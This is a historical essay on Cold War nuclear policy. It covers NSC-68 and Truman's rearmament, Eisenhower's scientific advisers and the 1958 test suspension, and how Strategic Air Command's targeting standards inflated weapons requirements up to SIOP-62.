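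NSC-68 did not produce that increase in the spring of 1950. On 12 April, Truman sent the paper to the National Security Council for further study, asked for specific programmes and their probable cost, and said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". A committee began work on estimates due in August. Officials at the Budget Bureau, who had persuaded Truman to adopt the ceiling, attacked the paper for its "neat dichotomy" between slavery and freedom and for neglecting American advantages in air, naval and nuclear strength. On 4 May, Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller than the current one, and three weeks later he repeated that there was a ceiling.

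There are some signs that Truman had begun to waver. In late April, Johnson reportedly told associates that the economy programme was dead and that he and Truman had shaken hands on it. Johnson also asked Congress for another $350 million. But Dwight Eisenhower, a widely admired general, had already told senators that the budget might need up to $500 million more, and Congress was pressing for an increase. Even if NSC-68 accounted for the whole $350 million, the increase was less than 3 per cent of the budget.

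North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. On 3 July, the Joint Chiefs approved force goals that they had drawn up without taking the war into account. They submitted these goals, 12 Army divisions and 69 Air Force wings by 1954, as their estimate of what NSC-68 required. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the Navy, had priced a broadly similar force at $15.3 billion a year, far below Nitze's $40 billion. By September, the Chiefs had raised their estimate for 1954 to 18 divisions and 95 wings. The text of NSC-68 had not changed, so it cannot explain the increase.

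The force goals changed with the course of the war. In November, when victory seemed close, the Chiefs cut their target for fiscal 1952 from 18 divisions to 16 and planned for about half a million fewer people in uniform, although they raised the number of wings from 78 to 84. Chinese forces then drove the Americans and their allies out of North Korea. In December, Truman approved 18 divisions and 95 wings and brought the deadline forward by two years, to June 1952. Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the North Korean invasion, and said "Korea saved us". Truman likewise told Congress, in his budget message for fiscal 1953, that the decision to rearm dated from the attack on South Korea. Poole calls the war's decisive effect on rearmament "incontestable".

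However, the war alone does not explain what Truman bought, because fighting in Korea did not require a force designed for a world war. Officials disagreed about what the invasion meant. The National Security Council staff first advised that it did not show a Soviet desire for general war. The Joint Chiefs replied that it should be seen as part of an all-encompassing Soviet plan. Truman came to share the broader view. In his April 1951 letter, he called Korea "only part of the Kremlin strategy" and wrote that most of the new money would prepare the country for all-out war.

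The timing of Truman's approval also suggests that Korea was not his only concern. The National Security Council adopted NSC-68's conclusions on 29 September 1950, with Truman presiding, and he signed them the next day. American troops had landed at Inchon two weeks earlier, the North Korean army was collapsing, and many people thought the war was won. A president concerned only with Korea would have had less reason to commit to a build-up lasting four or five years.

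Still, Truman could have reached the broader view without Nitze. He compared the invasion with the aggression of the 1930s, which he believed had led to world war because nobody resisted it. He had committed American forces by 30 June, and neither he nor Acheson asked Nitze how to respond. The Joint Chiefs had also been warning Johnson since April that their forces were too weak.

The war explains the size and speed of the increase better than NSC-68 does. NSC-68 probably had more effect on the scope of the increase, because it gave officials a worldwide programme that was already under study when the money became available. In July, Truman told them to plan four or five years ahead and to finish their response to the paper by September. It is impossible to tell how different their plans would have been without NSC-68.

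### An old goal and a new budget

In November 1948 Truman approved the goal of containing Soviet power, set out in NSC 20/4, a paper that Kennan had largely inspired. The aims were to reduce Soviet power until it no longer threatened other countries and to change how Moscow behaved abroad, if possible without war. NSC-68 quoted that paper and reaffirmed its objectives. It went somewhat further in hoping for a fundamental change in the Soviet system itself, but nothing suggests that Truman took this as a new goal. In his January 1951 budget message, he stated that the new emphasis on military preparedness "reflects no shift of purpose" (Truman Library, 1951).

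Truman gave up the objective of a capped defence budget. The cap had been part of containment as he understood it, since NSC 20/4 listed excessive armament among the things that could weaken the United States. In March 1950, a reporter asked him whether a $13 billion budget endangered the country. "Not in the slightest," he replied, adding that he would ask for more money if he thought it did. The cap thus depended on how much danger he believed the country faced, and after June he asked for more money four times within a year.

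Truman seems to have changed his mind about means rather than deferred to his advisers. In April, he refused to approve the paper even though Acheson, Johnson and all the Joint Chiefs had signed it. He approved it only after the invasion of South Korea had given him evidence of his own. He also did not adopt everything Nitze wanted. Near the end of Truman's presidency, Nitze complained that the country's military programmes had never matched the objectives in NSC-68 and similar papers.

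## Scientists, clean bombs and the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1958

Two groups of scientists gave Dwight Eisenhower opposite advice on nuclear testing, and his public position moved towards each in turn. In August 1956, he told Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the United States could safely stop testing. His reason, according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, was that Isidor Rabi had told him American weapons were better than Soviet ones.

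On 11 September, officials at the White House discussed an offer to stop testing the following July if other countries accepted inspection. Strauss resisted, asking whether the country could ever stop, according to the Eisenhower Library (1956) record. He argued that it needed tests to find out whether stored weapons were deteriorating and to learn how to control fallout, the radioactive debris from an explosion.

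Fallout had become a leading public objection to testing after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Strauss argued that people who worried about fallout had a reason to want more tests, because these would lead to weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower was using this argument by October 1956. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, he cited the National Academy of Sciences for the view that radiation from tests was a small fraction of what people received from nature and medical X-rays. He added that recent tests were "drastically reducing" the fallout from American weapons.

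### The meeting of 24 June 1957

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, presented new arms control proposals to the council in May 1957. A month later, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, who all opposed a test ban, came to see the president. Lawrence and Teller had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Mills worked with Teller at Livermore, a Californian weapons laboratory whose designs depended on tests. The three had just testified to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which asked Eisenhower to receive them.

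They told Eisenhower that continued testing could produce bombs with little fallout. He liked the idea so much that he suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow". Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that sharing would be unwise. Eisenhower seems to have thought of clean bombs as a way to spare civilians on both sides, while Teller wanted to keep an American advantage.

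Two days later, Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had listened to the same scientists but remained sceptical, and he wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban. In July, Eisenhower's staff reminded him that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had called talk of clean atomic weapons "stupid", according to notes of a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957).

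Eisenhower (1958) returned to the subject the next spring in *The President's News Conference*, where he announced a plan to invite United Nations observers to a large Pacific test that would demonstrate reduced fallout. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement*, an earlier version of the announcement, described the explosion as "better than 90% free of radioactive fallout".

### What "clean" meant

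In many hydrogen bombs, a jacket of uranium surrounds the fusion fuel, and fast neutrons from the fusion split the uranium atoms. This fission can produce much of the bomb's energy and most of its fallout, because split uranium leaves radioactive fragments and fusion leaves very few. Designers can make the bomb cleaner by replacing the uranium with a material such as lead, but this also makes it less powerful.

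After the White House meeting, Teller and Lawrence told reporters about weapons that were 96 per cent "pure". If this means that fusion supplied 96 per cent of the energy, a bomb with a yield of 10 megatons would still release

0.04 × 10 megatons = 0.4 megatons

from fission. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, so this "clean" bomb would leave roughly as many fission fragments as 27 Hiroshima bombs.

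The clean bomb designs were also too heavy for the missiles that the armed services were planning. Livermore's weighed six tons, and a rival from Los Alamos weighed more than eight. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated in letters to the Atomic Energy Commission that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. He sent the first letter in October 1956, eight months before Eisenhower met the three scientists. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had also warned that cleaner bombs meant lower yields. Brotherhood of the Bomb reports that Strauss ignored the warning.

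Even a bomb with no fission would not be absolutely clean, because the neutrons from fusion make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive. Designers considered absorbing the neutrons inside the bomb with boron, but they first had to slow the neutrons down with a plastic. One Livermore designer concluded that this left them back where they started, because the plastic itself produced radioactive carbon.

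Meanwhile, Livermore was developing a light warhead for submarine missiles. It got most of its energy from fission and produced much more fallout than earlier designs, so more testing would help produce dirtier weapons as well as cleaner ones. Nothing in Eisenhower's public remarks suggests that he knew this. The scientists may have told him only true things about the clean bomb, but he came away with a misleading idea of what continued testing would produce.

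### Rabi's complaint

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. On 29 October, Rabi met Eisenhower in person to present the findings of the government's Science Advisory Committee, which he chaired. The committee believed that the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect, so that an American nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set it off early and greatly weaken it. The Soviets seemed certain to find and correct the defect if they went on testing, so Rabi wanted the government to consider stopping tests at once. Eight years earlier, he and Enrico Fermi had proposed a conditional pledge against the hydrogen bomb, but only in writing.

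Rabi also said it had been "a great mistake" for Eisenhower to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower answered that he had seen them at the Joint Committee's request and thought them eminent in their field. He did not concede that he had heard only one side, but he asked whether the rival groups respected each other and said the first step was to bring them together and see how they resolved the matter.

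Eisenhower spoke more openly about the problem at a meeting on 6 January 1958, where he expressed great concern that the experts disagreed (National Security Council, 1958). Teller had written in *Foreign Affairs* that inspection might never work, while Rabi was urging a halt to testing, verified by inspection. Eisenhower observed that Stassen seemed to believe one group of scientists and that Strauss followed the other.

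Until then, Strauss had held a strong position between the scientists and the president. Strauss (1957) recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that in August Eisenhower had not wanted to decide about the next test series or the disarmament negotiations without hearing Strauss's opinion. But when Strauss justified very large bombs as a way to make up for poor aim, Eisenhower countered that a 40-megaton weapon would do only about 50 percent more damage than a 10-megaton one. He meant the radius of damage, which grows about 1.6 times when the yield quadruples. Herken attributes the remark to Rabi's influence.

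### Killian's committee and the Bethe panel

In November 1957, Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his special assistant for science and technology. He also moved Rabi's committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, with Killian as chairman. Scientists outside the Atomic Energy Commission now had a regular way to reach Eisenhower.

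The January meeting led to a study of a test halt. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University and a member of Killian's committee, chaired a panel of 11 people. Its members included York and another Livermore scientist, two scientists from Los Alamos, and officials from the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission. The panel had to assess what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if testing stopped, and whether monitors could detect cheating.

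The panel reported in late March. According to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, an adequate monitoring system would need about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, mobile inspection teams and some rights to fly over both countries. This was far closer to Teller and Lawrence's estimate of several score stations in the Soviet Union than to Stassen's proposal of eight or twelve. Rabi had suggested about half a dozen.

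Small underground tests remained the hardest to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The panel counted about 2,500 tremors a year in the two countries that were at least as strong as a one-kiloton underground explosion. Analysts could identify about 88 per cent of these as earthquakes, which left some 300 for inspectors to investigate.

The panel expected the United States to lead in nearly all weights of warhead by the end of 1958. If both countries kept testing, they would eventually reach the same physical limits, so a halt would slow the Soviet effort to catch up. But the Soviets would probably already have warheads for most of their major needs, and spying would narrow the gap even without tests.

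The panel was less enthusiastic about clean weapons than Eisenhower had been. These weapons had a military use where a bomb had to explode near the ground close to friendly troops or civilians. Elsewhere, an ordinary bomb would also produce much less fallout if it exploded high enough to keep its fireball off the ground. Lighter clean bombs tended to be less clean, and radioactivity induced in the soil would limit any improvement.

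The members couldn't agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage, but Killian's committee took a firmer view when it met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. According to its record of major actions (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959), the committee judged an agreement after the summer's Hardtack tests to be "greatly to the technical advantage" of the United States. It expected the American lead to last at least several years under an agreement and to disappear without one.

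### From technical talks to a suspension

In March 1958, shortly before the Bethe panel reported, Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year halt to testing after Hardtack. He argued that the United States needed good opinion abroad. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* shows that Strauss, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, strongly opposed him. Eisenhower asked whether a less formal announcement might do, then let the proposal drop.

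On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished an intensive series of nuclear tests, announced that it was stopping them. Eisenhower replied to Khrushchev on 8 April, the day Killian's committee began meeting in Puerto Rico. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he offered to work with the Soviets on the technical problems of inspecting a test halt. Until then the United States had tied an end to testing to an end to the production of nuclear weapons material. Eisenhower and Dulles now agreed to study a test halt without waiting for a halt to production, because control "in any field" would be a step forward.

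At the end of April, Dulles called in four senior outsiders: Alfred Gruenther, John McCloy, Walter Bedell Smith and Robert Lovett (Dulles, 1958, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*). Lovett had advised Nitze on how to sell NSC-68. The four heard Strauss, Quarles and Killian present their views. Dulles then told Eisenhower that testing was "a key to progress" in showing the world that the country wanted peace, according to a State Department (1958) memorandum.

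Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July and August to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. James Fisk of Killian's committee led the American delegation, which included Lawrence. Bethe recalled that Lawrence "surprised us" by accepting the idea of a ban. The experts concluded that a control system was feasible. On 22 August, the day after their conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for one year from the start of negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. He proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that the commission had strong feelings about ending tests but would accept his decision.

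### Technical findings and policy views

Critics accused Killian's scientists of passing off policy views as technical findings. The strongest evidence comes from the two weeks between the Bethe panel's report and the meeting in Puerto Rico. The panel, which included members from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, could not say whether a halt to testing would help the country militarily. Killian's committee, which had no members from either agency, used much the same facts to support an early agreement. The committee also made a political judgement when, by Bethe's later account, it ruled out stopping tests before Hardtack because the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission would never approve.

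Killian's defenders could point out that "technical advantage" is a narrower claim than "military advantage". A country can keep the better warheads and still lose something by forgoing new ones. The Bethe panel had also kept to its brief. Killian stated in a covering letter, which Lay (1958) circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, that the panel had excluded "any question of policy" about whether to suspend tests. All 11 members formally concurred in the report, although Herken writes that Major General Herbert Loper, one of the Pentagon's representatives, strongly dissented.

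Killian was more careful about the boundary the following year. In *Memorandum on Some Technical Factors Involved in Policy Decisions on Arms Limitations*, he told Eisenhower that technical factors were probably "of secondary importance to political and policy objectives". Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, told the president that suspension had become a political question rather than a technical one, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. These statements are a fair reply to the charge, but both men made them after Eisenhower had suspended testing.

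Teller thought the scientists were wrong on the technical questions too. That December, he complained that the Geneva delegation had overstated how easily monitors could detect small underground tests, according to *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958). Teller also feared that Killian would filter a letter he was writing to Eisenhower. A year and a half earlier, Rabi's side had worried about who reached the president.

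Teller was partly right about detection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows that Killian later had to tell Eisenhower that results from new underground tests had weakened the case for the Geneva inspection system. The Bethe panel had already warned that a bomb in softer ground might send out a much weaker signal than the one underground test it mentioned, and it had asked for more tests to find out.

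### Why Eisenhower stopped testing

Eisenhower's final goals changed little between 1956 and 1958. He wanted to keep the country secure and slow the arms race. At the October 1957 meeting with Rabi, he said that a delay in building the hydrogen bomb could have been fatal. He also recalled often saying that the United States should agree to stop testing while it was ahead. In January 1958, he told the National Security Council that the burdens of armament "hung heavy everywhere" and that the hope of disarmament must stay before the world.

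His instrumental objective did change. At first he wanted to continue tests while he sought a wider disarmament agreement, but he later sought a suspension of tests separate from any wider agreement. Teller and Lawrence had encouraged the first objective by raising his hopes for clean bombs. But Strauss had given him a milder version of the argument in 1956, so the June meeting strengthened a belief he already held. Killian's scientists helped move him toward a suspension by telling him that a halt would preserve the American lead. They too were shaping the president's objectives, and they had a policy of their own to promote.

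Eisenhower had other reasons to halt testing besides the scientists' advice. Dulles had asked for a halt before the Bethe panel reported, and the Soviet suspension made continued American testing look worse abroad. Eisenhower also agreed to technical talks before Killian's committee had given him its recommendation. The new advice probably mattered most because it weakened Strauss's claim to speak for science. In March, Eisenhower dropped Dulles's proposal when Strauss and the Pentagon opposed it, which comes close to deference. By August he had a scientific case for overruling them.

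Eisenhower could also have dealt with fallout without stopping all tests. Dulles wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Strauss had suggested to him that future tests take place only under conditions that ensured no fallout. A proposal of 30 July in State Department (1958) files would have limited each side to one megaton's worth of fission fallout a year, or allowed only tests that produced no fallout outside the test site. Both plans would have let Livermore continue its work on clean weapons. Eisenhower's choice of a full suspension suggests that he also cared about slowing the arms race and about opinion abroad, and clean bombs could do little to help with either.

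In February 1959, as doubts about detecting underground tests grew, Eisenhower asked Killian to look into a narrower ban. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the two sides would stop only atmospheric tests and underground tests large enough for monitors to detect.

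## How Strategic Air Command's target lists set weapons requirements, 1948 to 1961

While scientists argued in front of Eisenhower about nuclear testing, officers at SAC headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, were working out how many nuclear weapons the country needed. They seldom had to change a president's mind, because Truman and Eisenhower kept the decision to use the weapons for themselves and left the planning to the armed forces. The planners had to settle questions such as how sure a commander must be of destroying an airfield and what counts as destroying it. These questions look technical, but the answers largely determine the size of an arsenal.

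This division of work goes back to NSC 30, a paper on atomic warfare that the National Security Council approved in the autumn of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. NSC 30 left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the president. It required the armed forces to "be ready to utilize promptly and effectively all appropriate means available" and to plan accordingly.

In the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), the historian David Rosenberg describes the paper's origins. Truman had rejected the Joint Chiefs' first atomic war plan that spring and ordered one without atomic weapons, but Secretary of Defense James Forrestal later reversed the order. The council then meant to settle when and how the country might use the bomb, but instead endorsed a paper from the Air Force that argued against limiting the military's options. George Kennan and other civilian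 planners agreed to it.

In July 1948, Truman told defence officials that civilians should keep custody of nuclear weapons because the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and would "wipe out women and children and unarmed people", according to a diary entry by David Lilienthal quoted in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). But NSC 30 did not specify which targets planners should avoid or how much damage was enough. The paragraph that replaced it in 1956 set no specific limits either.

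### From a target to a number of bombs

In February 1956, the Joint Chiefs asked Strategic Air Command (SAC) how many weapons it would need in 1959. SAC's reply, the *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956), shows how planners turned a general instruction into a requirement. They listed the installations they wanted to destroy, chose aim points, which they called "desired ground zeros", and set a standard of damage. At airfields and other sites that supported Soviet air power, they wanted craters in the runways and a 90 per cent probability of collapsing every building above ground. For Eastern Europe they accepted a probability of 50 to 70 per cent.

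Next, the planners allowed for aircraft that would turn back or be shot down, bombs that would not explode and crews that would miss badly. An important target was too likely to survive if they assigned it only one aircraft and bomb. They also expected the decisive phase of the war to be too short to inspect the damage and attack again. They therefore wanted enough weapons in the first attack to make destruction nearly certain.

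The last step is a matter of probability. Suppose one weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target. The target then has a 0.4 chance of surviving one weapon, and a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of surviving two. In general, *n* weapons destroy the target with probability

1 − 0.4ⁿ.

The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, because censors removed SAC's own reliability figures before releasing the study. For a list of 1,000 targets, the formula gives these results.

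| Weapons per target | Chance of destroying each target | Total weapons | Targets expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 84% | 2,000 | 160 |
| 3 | 94% | 3,000 | 64 |
| 4 | 97% | 4,000 | 26 |

If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target, a planner who must be 80 per cent sure of destroying each target needs two weapons per target. A planner who must be 95 per cent sure needs four, because three give only about 94 per cent. Raising the standard therefore doubles the requirement. With 1,000 targets, going from three weapons per target to four takes another 1,000 weapons and destroys only about 38 more targets.

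Whether those 38 targets justify another 1,000 weapons depends partly on what they are. If they are bomber bases, aircraft from a few surviving bases could destroy American cities. The answer also depends on how much risk, expense and killing the country is willing to accept, which is a question for a president as much as for a general. Presidents seldom considered that question directly, because they usually saw the total but not the standard used to calculate it.

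The formula also assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is reasonable for mechanical faults but not for mistakes about the target. If the map shows an airfield in the wrong place, four bombs aimed there will miss just as one would, so extra weapons add less certainty than the formula implies.

### How the target lists grew

The 1948 war plan called for 133 atomic bombs on about 70 Soviet cities. Planners expected it to kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. A military panel led by Air Force general H. R. Harmon concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The panel still recommended using the bomb early, as the only way to do serious damage quickly.

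In 1949 the Joint Chiefs added refineries, power stations and other sites whose loss would slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, they gave first priority to destroying the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs. Unlike large cities, airfields could keep increasing in number, and every airfield that a bomber might use was a possible target. By 1955, planners had identified about 960 such airfields.

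General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC from 1948 to 1957, called the struggle to destroy these forces the "Air Power Battle". In a speech that Burr reproduces, he listed 954 targets for immediate attack, including bomber bases, command centres and weapons stores. He argued that the prospect of losing cities might deter the public, but that professional soldiers feared losing their means of attack.

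SAC's 1956 study went much further, listing 3,400 aim points. Nearly a third of them (1,055) were for targets that intelligence officers expected to appear by 1959 or had not yet located precisely. The study also included a restricted list of 1,209 aim points. In addition to the weapons for either list, SAC asked for a 60-megaton bomb, about 4,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

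The number of weapons rose too. The United States had 720 nuclear weapons in Truman's last year in office, according to Burr. Rosenberg gives figures of 2,280 for 1955, 12,305 for 1959 and more than 23,000 for 1961. Better intelligence revealed more targets, and the larger stockpile let planners assign weapons to them.

The Army also produced very large requirements. In 1956 and 1957, its leaders were considering a total of 151,000 nuclear weapons, most of them for the battlefield. They calculated that a typical field army might fire 423 in one day of intense combat. The Army was one of SAC's main critics, so its figures suggest that any service could arrive at an enormous number by working back from a list of tasks.

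### Blast without fire

SAC's planners calculated the damage from blast, the wave of high pressure that knocks buildings down, but not from fire. The historian Lynn Eden found that planners never systematically took fire into account during the Cold War. Burr (2004) reports in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* that Eden considers it a very conservative estimate that mass fires would double the damage from modern nuclear weapons.

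Eden traces the omission of fire damage to habits that began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts had assigned "vulnerability numbers" to different kinds of structure, which let them predict blast damage fairly accurately. They knew that nuclear explosions started fires, but thought the spread of fire depended on too many unknowns. Test officials made a house highly fire-resistant before a 1953 explosion to measure the blast alone. Each test improved the blast data, which gave analysts another reason to rely on that data.

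In 1956 SAC's planners gave a further reason for leaving fire out of their calculations. They needed to put Soviet airfields out of action at once, and they judged heat and radiation "relatively ineffective compared with blast". This made sense for runways, because fire does not crater them, but less sense for cities and factories. Suppose that counting fire raised a weapon's chance of destroying a factory from 60 to 80 per cent. Two weapons would then have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, but planners who left out fire would assign four to reach 95 per cent. The example shows only the direction of the error, because Eden's estimate is of total damage rather than this probability.

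In February 1957, Captain John Morse, an assistant to Lewis Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, told Strauss about a Pentagon study that found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

Leaving out fire damage made SAC appear to need more weapons and made those weapons appear likely to kill fewer people. A president who relied on the planners' figures would have underestimated both how much the existing arsenal could destroy and how many people its use would kill. No one need have intended this. Planners still left out fire after the arsenal had stopped growing. In the early 1990s, the deputy director of the target planning staff, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, who called fire "gravy," cancelled research on predicting fire damage.

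### A single plan for nuclear war

By the late 1950s, the Navy and the overseas commands had their own nuclear weapons and target lists. According to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing that the Joint Chiefs gave President John F. Kennedy, in March 1960 commands other than Strategic Air Command were planning to strike about half of the scheduled targets. Several commands sometimes wanted to attack the same place, and their aircraft could have got in one another's way.

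To find out whether a smaller force would be enough, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council in the spring of 1958 to study the minimum needed to deter an attack. He later asked it to study whether targeting military sites or cities would better serve that purpose. A staff under Lieutenant General Hickey completed the work, known as Study 2009, in February 1960. According to Rosenberg, the staff focused on how the United States could prevail in a war rather than how best to deter one. It was following a statement of war aims that the council had approved in March 1959. The staff recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, similar to SAC's existing list but smaller.

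On 12 February, Eisenhower approved the optimum mix and a minimum probability of 75 per cent that a weapon would reach its release point for each target. This was a rare case of a president approving one of the standards behind the requirement. Study 2009 had considered probabilities from 75 to 90 per cent, and Eisenhower adopted the lowest as the minimum.

The Joint Chiefs' targeting policy of August 1960 added standards for damage. It required a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces and to major command centres, and the same probability of severe damage to half of the industrial floor space in large cities. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, sent the text to Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*.

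The services also disagreed about who should write the plan. Kent, an Air Force officer involved in the proposal, recalls in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* that the Air Force set aside the question of who should command the nuclear forces and proposed that a joint staff in Omaha write a single plan. The Army and Navy opposed this. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought the Air Force was trying to weaken the Joint Chiefs' authority over nuclear planning, but he failed to convince Eisenhower. In August, Gates created the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. General Thomas Power, who also commanded SAC, directed it, and most of its members were SAC officers.

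In about four months, they selected 3,729 installations from more than 80,000 possible targets and covered them with 1,060 aim points. The result was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, gives a slightly different total of 1,043 aim points, with 706 in the Soviet Union and the rest in China and other communist countries.

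With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch 1,685 weapons. With at least 14 hours to prepare, it could launch 3,267, or about three for each aim point. The president could order the attack in retaliation or to forestall a Soviet attack that appeared imminent. According to figures from the writer Fred Kaplan in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2018), the weapons in a full attack would explode with the force of 7,847 million tons of TNT. Kaplan reports that planners expected the smaller force to kill 175 million people in the Soviet Union and China, and the full force 285 million.

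The Joint Chiefs produced lower figures in June 1961. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), they expected a full attack to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Poland was on the list largely because it had Soviet air defence sites. Burr warns that the planning staff's estimates are probably too low because it concentrated on blast.

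### The objections of November 1960

Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, to inspect the work in Omaha. After briefings from 3 to 5 November, Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff were following Study 2009 quite closely in choosing targets and damage levels, and that Study 2009 had itself followed SAC's earlier war plans. The guidance that Eisenhower had approved in February to direct SAC's planning was therefore based partly on SAC's own plans.

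Kistiakowsky thought that the staff had obeyed their directives but that the damage standards led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". He also criticised the failure to account for heat, fire and fallout. Gates had similar doubts. On 23 November, his military assistant told Power that counting only blast damage might have raised the weapons requirements unrealistically.

Burke called the plan a good first step but objected to the same standards. He pointed out that the ruined facilities at Hiroshima, which never worked again, would not have counted as sufficiently damaged. By the plan's criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had about 11 times the power of the bomb that devastated it in 1945. Navy leaders also feared that fallout could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy", according to the National Security Archive. The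 commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan put all communist countries on a single list, whether or not they had joined the war.

In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Burke asked for a group in Washington to test the plan in a war game under the Joint Chiefs' control, to get as unbiased an evaluation as possible. The Navy later ran its own game. When Power received the results in August 1961, he complained that civilian contractors might have compromised the country's war plans, though the Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. According to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), Power stopped his own staff's manual war games and had the information from them destroyed.

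Kistiakowsky briefed Eisenhower on 25 November. Eisenhower afterwards told his naval aide, Captain E. P. Aurand, that the presentation had "frightened the devil out of me". The number of targets and the size of the attack surprised him, and he wondered whether SAC should have one "whack" at each target instead of ten. This account comes from Aurand, whose service opposed the plan, but it fits Eisenhower's earlier search for a minimum force. On 2 December, the Joint Chiefs and Gates approved SIOP-62 with Eisenhower's support, and it took effect the following April.

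### Planning procedures or presidential policy

The most influential account of these events is Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). In Burr's summary, SAC became powerful and independent enough to plan massive attacks on ever longer target lists, while intelligence estimates encouraged the Air Force to demand weapons for those targets. The other services had serious doubts but could not restrain SAC. Eisenhower shared their concerns but could not change the outcome.

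Rosenberg's account explains the number of weapons per target well. Eisenhower approved a minimum delivery probability of 75 per cent, but the planners achieved an average of 85. If each weapon had an even chance of getting through, two would give a 75 per cent chance that at least one arrived, but it would take three to pass 85. Exceeding the minimum was not disobedience, but it made the plan larger than Eisenhower's standard required.

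Caution at several stages of the calculation can greatly increase the number of weapons required, even if nobody intends an excessive total. A planner who gives each weapon a 0.6 chance of success and accepts 80 per cent certainty needs two weapons per target, while one who lowers the chance to 0.4 and demands 95 per cent needs six. In 1961, the Pacific commander's representative in Omaha complained of this pattern, saying that planners gave the enemy every advantage and downgraded American capabilities. He warned that if it continued, planners would find a use for every available weapon in the next plan.

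Others suspected a financial motive. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, said in 1980 that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (Wyrick 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer, also faults SAC, blaming SIOP-62 on its isolation and describing the plan as a case of bureaucratic overreach. SAC had a large budget at stake. According to *Bomber* (Meilinger 2012), it controlled a third of the Air Force budget by the end of the 1950s, when the Air Force received nearly half of all defence spending.

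But SAC's critics had budgets to defend too. The Navy wanted a smaller target list that favoured its new Polaris missile submarines, which were hard for an enemy to destroy. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on targeting acknowledged that budgets would probably influence everyone's judgement. A service's financial interest is a reason to check its figures, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

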